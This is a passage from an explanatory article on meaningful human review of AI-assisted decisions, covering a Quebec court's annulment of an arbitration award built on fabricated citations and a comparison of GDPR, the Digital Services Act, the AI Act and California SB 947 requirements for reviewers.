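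They also argued that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to an AI tool. Using AI isn't on the law's closed list of reasons for annulling an award, but failing to follow the agreed procedure is. The judge reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often don't discover that their first impression was wrong until they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret. They may use assistants and research tools, provided they remain responsible for the reasoning.

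There was no direct proof that the arbitrator had used AI. The health authority argued that the court needed an expert to establish it, but the judge needed only to find it more likely than not. The award cited an article that couldn't be found, as well as three court decisions and an arbitration award that didn't exist. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. These five sources were the only legal authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, so the judge concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

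The false citations are strong evidence that the arbitrator didn't check his sources, but weaker evidence that a model chose the outcome. He could have decided that the claim was late and then used a tool to find support. The judge's reasoning also applies in that case, since seriously checking the sources might have made the arbitrator reconsider. Or he might have found the genuine Court of Appeal decision and reached the same result. The court annulled the award without finding that its outcome was wrong, so the legal test is very different from a verifier's accuracy score.

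The judge limited the ruling to serious failures. A court has to weigh the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the process and the effect on the award, so one false citation on a minor point might not be enough. He also distinguished earlier cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Those challenges failed because the evidence showed that officers, not the software, had made the decisions. An organisation that wants to defend its own reviews should keep evidence that its reviewers made the decisions.

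The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a detailed commentary on the case, mentions no appeal. It also notes that the ruling depends on what the parties agreed. If they had chosen to let an AI system decide, there would be much less room to annul the award on this ground. Parties who use the AAA's AI Arbitrator at least know beforehand that a model will draft the decision. For other cases, the commentary quotes guidance from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, which advises arbitrators not to use AI tools for any legal analysis that could influence their decisions. This professional guidance is stricter than the Quebec ruling, but it is not law.

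### What makes a review more than a signature

These laws and cases suggest that a real review requires a reviewer with authority to change the result, access to the evidence, enough competence to understand it and enough time to use it. The table shows which of these conditions each law requires and which come only from regulators' guidance.

| Law | Authority | Evidence | Competence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
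| **GDPR, Article 22** | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Not in the article |
| **UK, Articles 22A–22D** | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance | Not in the articles |
| **Digital Services Act, Article 20** | The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint justifies it | Not specified | Required | Complaints need a timely answer, but there is no minimum for reading them |
| **AI Act, Articles 14 and 26** | Required | Required for understanding the system and its output | Required | Not specified, though overseers must have "necessary support" |
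| **California, SB 947** | The employer can't use an output that the reviewer rejects | Required, but may be the system's own data | Not in the official digest | Not in the official digest |

A regulator may still apply the entries marked "guidance" when deciding whether a person was meaningfully involved. But a company that ignored them could argue that its arrangement met the wording of the law, and a court would have to decide.

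Human overseers may need access to more evidence than the AI Act's text might suggest. An overseer who understands how a credit model works can still miss an error in one applicant's file. To judge that case, they need the applicant's income records and explanation as well as the model's score.

Time is the condition the laws specify least, but a reviewer needs it to use the other three. Hossain and colleagues' tests with volunteers showed that reading evidence is slow. An employer could give a qualified manager full authority and every relevant record, but only a morning to review 200 dismissals. The manager's signature would be on all of them, and a court would have to infer from the workload whether anyone had reviewed them.
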